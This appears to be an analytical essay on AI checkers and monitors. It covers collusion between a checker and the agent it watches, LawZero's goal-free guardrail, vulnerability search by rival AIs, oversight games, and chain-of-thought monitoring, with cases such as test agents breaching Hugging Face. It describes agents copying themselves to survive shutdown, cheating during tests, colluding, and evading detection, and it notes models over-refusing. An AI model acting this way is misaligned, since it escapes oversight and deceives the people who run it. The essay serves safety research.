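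Adding safeguards can still help. One reply was that people on the forum overestimate how difficult security is and that partial successes count. A company can also choose safeguards that look for different things, such as unusual use of computing power and suspicious computations inside the model, but it has no reliable way to calculate how much risk remains.

A commenter who had worked at Google defended error correction but did not claim it works the first time, because engineers discover new kinds of failure as they go. This limitation is serious if Yudkowsky is right that people will get only one try with the first AI able to kill everyone. The limitation matters less for weaker systems, whose failures people can survive and learn from.

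### One safeguard among several

Wentworth told a commenter that he mainly objected to plans that make one AI saving people from another "the primary mechanism of alignment". He accepts that people could add a checker to a plan that solves the hard part some other way, perhaps through excellent interpretability (tools for understanding the computations inside a model). But those tools would provide nearly all the protection, and the checker might do harm by making the system more complicated.

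Wentworth's objection is strong against a company that depends on its checker alone. It is much weaker if the company also limits what the agent can do and has people review its work, because those measures may stop a danger the checker missed. The main exception is when the checker creates false confidence. Even the commenter who proposed the one-bit alarm conceded that someone might overestimate its protection and become more reckless.

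A checker that stops a third of dangerous incidents reduces the harm by a third if the company using it runs the same number of risky tasks as before. If the company responds by running one and a half times as many, the benefit is gone. If it wrongly believes that the checker stops 90% of incidents, it might run ten times as many, expecting the same harm as without the checker. The actual harm would be almost seven times as great.

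A checker's apparent success can also mislead. Karnofsky describes developers who catch AIs behaving deceptively, then retrain them or take them out of use. Incidents become rarer and many people conclude that the AIs are becoming safer, but some of the remaining AIs may only have become better at avoiding detection. Yudkowsky similarly argues that training an AI against a detector of misaligned thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. If developers retrain the suspect system until the checker stops raising alarms, the lack of alarms is no longer good evidence of safety. They could keep a second checker out of the training process and see whether it still raises alarms.

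## The case for building the checker differently

Drexler and Bengio both accept that one AI can check another, but only if the checker is built differently from the AI it checks. Drexler would use many AIs with different training, knowledge and tasks, and would assume that any of them might lie. Bengio wants a checker that has no goals and so has nothing to gain by lying.

### Making collusion hard to arrange

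Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with a purpose. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from part of that work, he proposes dividing a large project among separate systems. Several AIs compete to propose plans and criticise them. Humans choose a plan, with advice from AIs that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry it out in small steps, while other AIs check budgets, milestones and legal compliance and report to humans.

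He then asks when collusion would be a losing strategy even for a purely self-interested AI. The first column of the table lists his six conditions.

| Condition | How it makes collusion harder | Common practice that works against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many AIs | More parties have to agree, and each gets a smaller share | Pairing one agent with one checker |
| A single defector ruins the plot | Each AI has to rely on all the others | Ignoring an alarm unless most checkers agree |
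| Different histories and opposed objectives | The AIs have less to gain from the same outcome | Using copies of one model as agent and checker |
| Few channels of communication | The AIs struggle to make or confirm a deal | Giving agents a shared memory |
| One-off decisions that others can barely observe | Nobody can reward or punish a partner later | Running agents together for days or weeks |
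| No shared knowledge of the situation | An AI can't tell whether the others would join in | Training every model on much the same internet text |

The invented numbers from Yudkowsky's kind of deal show how the first two conditions work. An honest report was worth 0.1 to the checker, and silence was worth 0.15, a 30% chance of getting half the future. Now add a second checker that must also stay silent and wants an equal share. Each of the three AIs would get a third of the future, so silence is worth 0.1, the same as reporting. If there is a 10% chance that the other checker will talk, silence is worth only 0.09, so the first checker does better by reporting the plot. This would not work on an AI that values a hundredth of the future almost as much as half of it, because it would lose little by sharing.

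The effect disappears if the AIs are copies of one model, because they all have the same goal and so no conflicting interests. They also respond alike to the same input, so each can predict what the others will do without communicating.

Drexler expects developers to meet his conditions for commercial reasons. Varied systems produce better proposals, varied critics catch more bad ones, and a fixed model that forgets each job gives steadier results. But developers also have commercial reasons not to meet them. Memory, long assignments and teams of identical agents are useful too, and companies have adopted all three.

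The simplest version of the proposal has one checker and one suspect system, the fewest parties possible. It still meets the second condition, because one honest report ends the plot. The shipping company could meet others by buying its checker from a different developer and starting it with no memory for each night's records. The company could not close every channel between the two systems, because the agent writes part of the transcript that the checker reads.

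Yudkowsky's objection still applies to AIs clever enough to verify one another's commitments. Drexler claims only that people can find arrangements in which collusion fails, not that every group of AIs will stay honest. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but a company still has to know that its own arrangement prevents collusion. Drexler's argument also concerns systems that answer questions and whose inputs people control, which could describe a checker but not an agent that runs a company's computers.

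### A predictor with no goals

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio says he thinks the problem starts in training, which he describes in two stages. First, a model learns to imitate text written by people pursuing their own goals. Then developers use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely through trial and error. If the resulting agents have overlapping goals, they have a reason to communicate and cooperate. A checker trained the same way could therefore have more in common with the suspect system than with the people it is supposed to warn.

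*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" instead. The paper argues that an AI can threaten human control only if it has intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. The Scientist AI would have great intelligence but no goals, and it could only estimate probabilities. It would not value even half the universe, so another AI would have nothing to offer it in return for silence.

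LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, relies on two changes to training. In the first, which LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* calls "contextualization", developers separate established facts, such as measurements and mathematical proofs, from records of what somebody said. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio discussed what happens when many people say that the Earth is flat. The model has to explain why they say so, and a false belief explains it better than a flat Earth does.

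This would be useful in a checker. If the shipping company's agent wrote "this is a routine backup", the checker would treat as fact only that the agent wrote those words, and would still have to estimate whether they were true. LawZero expects the same treatment to weaken the trick of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, but says this needs more study.

The second change is "consequence invariance", which means that developers score the model only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, never on what happens after it answers. If later events affected its score, it might learn to make its predictions come true, like a Brazil footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly on purpose. The model can still predict what its answers would cause, but training doesn't teach it to prefer one result to another.

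### Two theories and a threshold

The 2025 design has three parts. The first generates theories that could explain the data. The second, the "inference machine", answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more plausible theories. The third, the guardrail, blocks a proposed action if its estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

A theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that theory. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so simpler theories have higher priors.

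Suppose the shipping company's agent asks to copy its files to a rented server, and the Scientist AI has only two theories. In the first, the agent is making a backup. In the second, it is preparing to keep running after a shutdown. With invented numbers, the calculation goes like this:

1. The shutdown theory takes three more bits to write down, so it starts with an eighth of the backup theory's weight.
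2. Nobody assigned the agent a backup. Records like these would have a 5% chance of appearing under the backup theory and a 40% chance under the shutdown theory, which is eight times as likely.
3. The two factors cancel out, so each theory ends up with a weight of 50%.
4. The risk of serious harm from copying the files is 1% under the backup theory and 60% under the shutdown theory. The average is 30.5%.
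5. The company's threshold is 5%, so the guardrail blocks the copy. It can also pass the case to a person, which makes it a checker that warns.

A conventionally trained network could have settled on the backup theory alone and put the risk at 1%. Bengio and colleagues consider such overconfidence a safety hazard. They would likewise weigh all the plausible readings of an ambiguous safety rule, and reject an action even if it is dangerous under only some of them.

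Averaging can also hide a danger. If new evidence cuts the shutdown theory's weight to 2%, the average risk falls to about 2.2% and the guardrail allows the copy. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A vote gives the wrong answer if that member is in the minority. Relying on the most pessimistic member would be safe, but that member's theory may be very implausible.

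The proposed guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by its risk estimate, picks the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's estimate. The backup theory scores 0.98 × 0.01, or 0.0098, and the shutdown theory scores 0.02 × 0.6, or 0.012, so the guardrail uses the 60% estimate and blocks the copy. It would stop blocking the copy only if the shutdown theory's weight fell below about 1.6%.

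They prove that, after enough independent observations from an unchanging source, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior probability above zero. They also derive bounds for observations that are not independent, which is closer to a checker watching an agent that adapts.

A newer version of the guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison in log-odds, which amounts to measuring how many times an action multiplies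 the odds of harm.

A guardrail based on that measure can allow a large increase in risk and block a tiny one. Raising a risk from 30% to 40% multiplies the odds by about 1.6, while raising it from one in a million to one in 100,000 multiplies them by ten. A guardrail with a limit of two would therefore allow the first action and block the second. A company could avoid this by also limiting the total risk.

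### What LawZero has built so far

Most of the published work is theory. LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). It first aimed to build a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models, and had not decided what its eventual product would be. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

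Bengio described two kinds of experiment to Wiblin. In one, LawZero trains small models from scratch with the new method and compares them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it takes existing models with downloadable weights and trains them further to behave more like a Scientist AI. The second is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

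LawZero has also published an experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. This raises the possibility that a model can notice when it is in training, but the experiment did not test a Scientist AI.

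Parts of the design are still only specifications. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for contextualization in 2026 but gave no finished algorithm for it. The 2025 paper acknowledged that researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only in narrow fields, with short theories and networks much smaller than the leading models.

The first guardrails may also lack the training that is supposed to make them trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues would first adapt existing language models, so a customer could be using one language model to guard another. They would later train a system from scratch, because a model that began by imitating people could have absorbed human-like goals.

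### Whether a predictor can keep up

Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, since a more capable agent might find a way around it. Agents learn by acting, failing and trying again, and a system that only predicts might never become as skilled at hacking or persuasion.

One reply is that a checker has an easier task, because it only has to judge an action the agent has proposed rather than invent a plan. Bengio also argues that a model that learns causes will cope better with unfamiliar situations than one that imitates text. Wiblin doubted this, because companies would presumably be investing in the method if it produced more capable models. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already do.

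Catching a particular system is easier than finding routes that nobody has thought of, which requires a search. Ordinary software could run that search by asking the predictor thousands of questions, such as whether a certain series of commands would open a certain server, and following up the promising answers. But then the software and the predictor together would be pursuing a goal. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent in much this way.

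Bengio has since become more optimistic about such agents, and told Wiblin that the same mathematics could give them similar guarantees. But the safety case he and his colleagues published three months later does not cover agents built on the predictor, so for now the argument for a checker without goals is much stronger for catching than for finding routes.

Cost is another obstacle to equal capability. LawZero can reuse standard network designs, training algorithms and much of the usual data, but it had raised only about $35 million by April 2026, and building a model to match the leading ones would cost billions. Critics mentioned in the same interview fear that its model will arrive too late to matter. Bengio answers that the stakes justify trying several approaches, even if this one isn't guaranteed to work.

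### Goals that nobody intended

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why a system is unlikely to develop goals that its designers tried to leave out. The model learns from fixed data without acting on the world, and it keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. A theory that included a hidden agenda would also need a longer description, and ten extra bits would divide its prior probability by 1,024. Finally, planning a takeover would use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions.

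The length penalty applies to the theories, however, and a goal might instead arise in the neural network that evaluates them. The 2026 safety case acknowledges this. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would have to show up in the network's explanations, or else produce a coordinated pattern of errors that training tends to remove.

They turn this reply into a bound. Take all the predictors that fit the training data equally well, and let R be the fraction that would be dangerous before training favours any of them. R is the largest such fraction at any level of fit. C is the most that training can multiply the fraction. Then:

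probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, or very large ones, and that C is small because training never rewards harmful consequences. These arguments give reasons to expect a low probability, but they don't measure it. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero calls the result a formal case resting on assumptions and says the paper proposes experiments to test them.

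The bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes or inputs designed to mislead the predictor, and a checker needs protection against both. A scientist asking about a new drug has little reason to mislead the system, but a rogue AI has a strong reason to, and it writes much of what the checker reads. The rogue AI might succeed if the checker underestimates the danger of just one step, and the checker could make that mistake without having a hidden goal.

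### Estimates of rare harms

A threshold is only useful if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. People can check this for common events by counting. To be 95% confident that a risk is below one in a million, they would need about three million comparable cases without harm. A takeover by a rogue AI has no comparable cases to count.

Bengio and colleagues would have the system estimate its own uncertainty and use a stricter threshold when it is unsure. Trusting the most worrying plausible theory also helps. Both measures make the guardrail block more harmless actions, and a company that loses too much work to these blocks will be tempted to loosen the threshold. Neither measure helps if the true explanation is not among the theories the system considers.

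Small risks can also add up. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing harm, a guardrail with a 1% threshold allows them all, and the chance that at least one causes harm is about 39%. The guardrail therefore has to assess whole plans as well as single actions. LawZero intends its system to analyse an AI's history along with its current actions, which would make this possible.

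An honest predictor can still be wrong, so Drexler's demand for variety applies even to checkers that would never collude. Bengio and colleagues suggest guarding one Scientist AI with another instance of the same system. If their training data left out a certain danger, both would probably miss it. Bengio's plan for agents goes further and uses a single model both to propose actions and to judge their risk. According to Wiblin's summary, this removes the conflict between agent and guardrail, because neither would be trying to defeat the other. But they would also share the same mistakes, so if the model misunderstood what counts as harm, the agent could propose a harmful action and the guardrail would approve it.

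## Whether an equal could find the dangerous routes first

An AI is poorly suited to approving the actions of another AI that thinks like it, but the similarity can help it find routes a rogue AI could use. If a rogue AI could find a flaw in a server, an equally skilled AI with access to the same server and enough time could find it too. The checker can also start looking now, while the rogue AI may not exist yet. If this argument is right, people could learn of the dangerous routes and close them before an AI tried to use them.

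The argument shows that the checker could find each flaw, but not that it will. A large program may contain more flaws than any one search finds, and two equally skilled searchers can find different ones.

### One opening is enough

Suppose the shipping company's software has 100 flaws that a rogue AI could use. The checker finds 60 of them, and the company fixes them all. A rogue AI of equal skill also finds 60. If both lists are random, the rogue AI will have found about 60% of the 40 flaws that the checker missed. It can still use those 24 or so flaws, and it may need only one of them.

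Even if a much better checker found 99 of the 100 flaws, there would still be a 60% chance that the rogue AI had found the last one.

But the company can search again. In the table, each search has a 60% chance of finding each flaw, independently of earlier searches, and the rogue AI searches once.

| Searches by the checker | Flaws still open | Open flaws the rogue AI knows | Chance that it knows at least one |
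|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 24 | over 99% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 98% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.6% |

If the checker and the rogue AI each search five times, the chance in the last column is 64%. Equal skill is therefore not enough, and the company's checker has to search more than the rogue AI does.

Some flaws are also harder to find than others. Suppose that five of the 100 have only a 2% chance of being found in any one search by either AI. After ten searches by the checker, about four of these would still be open, but a rogue AI that searched once would have only about an 8% chance of finding any of them. A rogue AI with an unusual talent would be more dangerous to the company, because it could easily find flaws that the checker would never notice.

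The rule that one opening is enough can also overstate the attacker's advantage. A rogue AI may have to get past several barriers in a row, and the company can stop it by closing every route through any one of them. If there are three barriers and the company has an independent 30% chance of fully closing each, it has a 66% chance of closing at least one.

### When both find the same flaws

Real searchers are unlikely to find flaws at random, because some flaws are easier to spot. Suppose both AIs find the same 50 easy flaws, and each finds a random ten of the other 50. Each still finds 60, but the rogue AI has eight open routes instead of 24. If the two lists were identical, it would have none.

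A copy of the suspect system could therefore be a good choice for finding routes, even though it would be a bad choice for judging that system's behaviour. However, a misaligned copy might not report what it found. A company could run both a copy and a different model, to cover the flaws the suspect system was likely to find and some that only another AI would notice.

Comparing two lists can also help a company estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If a system has 100 flaws and two checkers each find 60 at random, about 36 will be on both lists, and 60 × 60 / 36 gives the total of 100.

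The method fails when both checkers find the easy flaws. In the example with 50 easy flaws, their lists would share about 52 flaws, which gives an estimated total of 69. Together the checkers would have found 68, so the company would think one flaw was left when there were 32.

### The defender's advantages

A company can give its checker the source code, the design documents and a test copy of the system, while an outside attacker may have to probe the system without them. This advantage disappears for open-source software, which anyone can read. It is also small against an agent that works inside the company and has read the same files.

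Computing power is probably a more dependable advantage, because the company can openly run thousands of searches, while a rogue AI would have to hide its own.

The company can also start early, though perhaps not by much. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The warning covered attackers using AI in general, but fixing the same weaknesses would also close routes a rogue AI could use.

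Finally, engineers can help the checker by telling it which parts of a program matter most, confirming what it finds and changing the code. But the more people who know about a flaw, the more likely somebody is to reveal it before the repair is ready.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The history of one flaw goes back to a 2024 security audit. Mihail Kirov, an engineer who worked on the audit, writes in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that he reported two problems in the affected part of PHP and filed one as just a crash.

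PHP's developers knew of no way to take over a server through the flaw and worried that a fix would break other software. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that work on the fix stalled and restarted for months.

*PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that in early August 2026 the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to work out how an attacker could take control of a PHP server. Kirov writes that three teams independently turned the same flaw into a working attack within six weeks. His employer sells AI security tools, so it benefits from alarm about such flaws, but the overlap is good evidence for the argument from equal ability, because capable searchers looking at the same code found the same route.

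The earlier audit shows that finding a flaw is only part of finding a route. People had known about the problem for two years without realising what an attacker could do with it. A checker might list the dangerous flaw among many minor bugs, and the company still wouldn't know which to fix first.

Pearlman reports that the repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, while a small group kept the secret for about ten weeks. On 20 October the flaws' reference numbers appeared on forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. PHP released the fixes the next day, earlier than planned. Many organisations took their websites offline, though Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes that these shutdowns were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites.

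*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did, which fits the known dates. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first known attempts to use the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the fixes. The defenders had found the flaws about ten weeks before those attempts, but the repair took slightly longer than ten weeks.

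Mass activity began shortly after the release. A published fix helps attackers as well as defenders, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Servers whose owners are slow to install the fix may then be in more danger than before. A rogue AI could attack those servers without finding any flaws itself.

### The cryptography warning

About six weeks after the PHP release, AI companies warned of weaknesses that would be harder to repair. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Both companies told the US government before the public, and they are withholding their methods. Neither company named the affected algorithms or said whether both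 had found the same weaknesses.

Less serious findings had come earlier in the year. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's researchers used the Mythos Preview model to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to improve attacks on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. Within five months, the two companies announced weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on.

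Officials had started to respond before the announcement:

- On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that its guidance also suggested larger versions of some older methods as a stopgap.
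- The same day, ONCD, NSA and CISA's *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* gave the view of the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
- On 3 December NIST (2026), the US standards institute, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to speed up the switch.
- Also on 3 December, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the agency kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030 for the most important systems.

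Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The defenders were lucky with the timing. PHP's developers had to write their repair, but a replacement for the weakened cryptography, based on different mathematics, already existed, and about 70% of British internet traffic used it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, had argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, provided that it did not break the new methods too. If the weaknesses had also affected the new methods, the warning would have come with no obvious remedy.

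Even a complete switch would leave some information exposed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. New cryptography protects the messages people send from now on, but cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied.

The AI companies also may not have been the first to find the weaknesses. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of them. A rogue AI would have at least as much reason as an intelligence agency to keep such a discovery secret, so a company that finds a flaw and sees no sign of an attack can't conclude that it was the first to find it.

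Soghoian also objects to how little the public was told. By 4 December, security experts were using hints in the NSA's guidance to guess which algorithms were affected. He feared a rushed switch that would cost more than a planned one and knock important systems offline. Secrecy makes the route harder for attackers to find, but it also leaves everyone else less able to decide what to replace first.

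In both cases, people decided what the AI should examine, and no rogue AI was competing with them. PHP and internet cryptography are also among the most closely studied technologies. A rogue AI could instead choose a neglected program, such as the shipping company's old scheduling software, which no outside researcher has a reason to inspect, so the company's own checker would have to search it.

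Safeguards might hold back that checker but not a rogue AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. This is sensible, but the model could also refuse to help a customer test its own defences. A rogue AI that had escaped its developer's control might no longer have those safeguards.

### Games between overseers and deceivers

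Researchers can study the effect of a gap in ability by making AIs play against each other. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had up to 14 language models play both sides of four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, from a public website where people compare chatbots. They also rated each model separately at overseeing and deceiving in each game.

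| Game | The overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success against a deceiver 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AIs is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | Deceiver | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

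A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. The result for Debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

The percentages are projections from lines fitted to the results, not scores from actual matches. They also assume that people use the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions a similar 2024 finding that weak language models can judge stronger ones in some conditions but fail when the gap in capability is too large.

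Equal general ability does not produce an even contest, because the two sides have different tasks. Engels and colleagues use the standard Elo formula, where O is the overseer's rating at the game and D is the deceiver's:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − O)/400))

Suppose a game favours the overseer by 400 points when both AIs have the same general ability. The overseer then wins 91% of the time. If each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating, the overseer's chance falls to 50% against a deceiver 400 points stronger, and to 9% against one 800 points stronger. Splitting the 800-point gap into four equal steps would raise the 9% to about 33%. The researchers found that extra steps generally don't help in a game that favours the deceiver at equal ability.

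The overseer's chance against an equally capable deceiver can also change as both AIs improve. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the overseer gains more from general ability than the deceiver does, so its chance should rise as both get stronger. In Backdoor Code, the deceiver gains more. In a hypothetical contest that starts even, if the deceiver gained 100 more Elo points than the overseer, the overseer's chance of winning would drop from 50% to 36%.

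Of the four, Backdoor Code is the most like looking for dangerous routes, since the overseer has to find a flaw in a program. Overseers started with an advantage, and even the strongest deceivers won only about half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger deceivers did better because more of their hidden functions worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot. That improvement should stop once nearly all of them work, so the trend may be less worrying than it looks.

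The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers instructed them to deceive. Stronger models might learn to hide flaws better. The programs were also short, while a real flaw may depend on several files that each look harmless. The overseer examined only one program at a time. An overseer that spotted 90% of hidden flaws would do very well in the game, but it would miss ten in a company that had 100.

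## What information the checker would need

In the Backdoor Code game, the overseer received the whole program it had to judge. A checker watching a real AI agent may see only part of what the agent does, and it can't make up for missing evidence with skill. A checker looking for routes mainly needs the software it is searching, while one trying to catch a particular system needs evidence of what that system has done and, if possible, why.

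### Four levels of access

Evidence about a suspect system comes in four levels, each usually harder to get than the one before. The first is the system's visible effects on the world, and the second is logs of its actions. The third is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. The fourth is its training data and internals, meaning its weights (the numbers set by training) and the computations they produce. The table applies these levels to the night when the shipping company's agent rented servers.

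| Level | What the checker might learn | Who usually holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visible effects | Somebody rented servers that the company did not need | The supplier, whoever pays the bill, and anyone harmed |
| Logs of actions | The agent rented them and copied its own files there | The company running the agent |
| Chain of thought | The agent wrote that it wanted to survive a shutdown | The agent's developer, which may show customers only a summary |
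| Internals and training data | Training had rewarded similar behaviour in the past | The developer, although anyone can download the weights of some models |

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how different the levels can be. The intruders were agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, looking for ways to cheat on the test. Hugging Face could see the effects and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual requests on its own network. According to OpenAI's technical report, nothing at that point suggested a link to Hugging Face. Staff made the connection the next day, after finding Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and learning that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

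The chain of thought was far more explicit, and one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" while it was under way. But OpenAI needed records of earlier training runs to explain where the behaviour might have come from. It found that training had rewarded some agents for cheating, and that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the runs.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, argues that outsiders who examined only the finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

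A higher level is not always more reliable. An AI's written reasoning can leave out the real reasons for a decision, and researchers can interpret only part of what happens inside a model. The shipping company learns less from the supplier's bill, but the agent would find the bill harder to fake.

### Four teams and a hidden aim

An experiment can show what investigators with less access would have concluded, which an incident can't. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an aim that it would not reveal, then asked four teams with unequal access to find out what was wrong with it.

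The aim concerned reward models, programs that score an AI's answers during training. The researchers first trained the language model on invented documents about faults in reward models, such as a tendency to give higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. Then they rewarded it for exploiting some of these faults. It also began to exploit faults it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

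The teams had three days and did not know the aim or how the researchers had produced it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included studying the model's internal computations, searching the training data, and asking the model questions meant to expose odd behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would, and it failed. A team with only that access might notice chocolate in a strange number of recipes, but without the training documents it would have little reason to connect the chocolate with reward models.

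This is suggestive evidence, but there were only four teams. Even if access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which mattered more. The data may have been unusually helpful, because it contained documents describing the faults that the model exploited. A model that developed an aim nobody intended might have no such documents in its training data.

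### Reading the reasoning as well as the actions

Many companies that run AI agents will never get the models' weights, so it matters how much a checker can learn from the chain of thought alone. OpenAI studied this with 13 evaluations of how well a monitor could predict a model's behaviour. Winsome Marketing's *OpenAI's Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. It also reports that monitors generally did better when the model reasoned for longer, though they still missed some things.

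Seeing the agent's reasoning helps the checker partly because many actions have innocent explanations. Downloading a software package looks like ordinary work unless the agent has just written that it hopes to use the package to get onto the internet. The reasoning can also reveal a plan before the agent takes the first harmful step, which gives people more time to respond.

In July, OpenAI already had monitors of this kind covering many of its main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. But *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It adds that the system in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began on 11 July, so that alert would have come by about 10 July, about nine days before the one that exposed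 the agents.

That estimate may overstate how well the monitors would have done. OpenAI used hindsight during its investigation to improve their detection of the kinds of behaviour involved, so a version from early July might have done worse. Reviewing actions before they take effect could also have helped. OpenAI later tested a separate tool in which a second model does this for an agent's riskier actions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

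Fortune (2026) doubts that monitoring the chain of thought is a strong defence, because the AI analysts that later helped investigate the incident often got things wrong. But those analysts had to reconstruct several days of activity by about 1,200 agents, which is much harder than a monitor's job of noticing a single passage that deserves a person's attention.

The gap in coverage was probably a bigger problem in July than any weakness in the monitors. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its AI activity and its checker recognises 95% of the dangerous runs it sees. The checker catches about 86% of all dangerous runs if they are spread evenly, but none if they all fall in the unmonitored 10%. OpenAI's unmonitored activity included tests of hacking skill with some safeguards switched off, where a company should expect more trouble than usual. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever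 a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or evaluation.

### Testing a rival's models

A developer can give its own checker all four levels of access. A checker from a different company should be less likely to collude with the model or share its errors, as argued earlier, but it would probably have less information because companies rarely let competitors see how their models work.

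In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other to look for blind spots in their own testing, as *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes. They published the results that August. Each company could send questions to versions of the other's models that had fewer safeguards than the public ones. They did not exchange weights or training data, so each was in much the same position as the team that failed to find the hidden aim.

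Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated high-stakes situations, often in long conversations. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came out better aligned than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were more willing to help with misuse. In OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more false statements.

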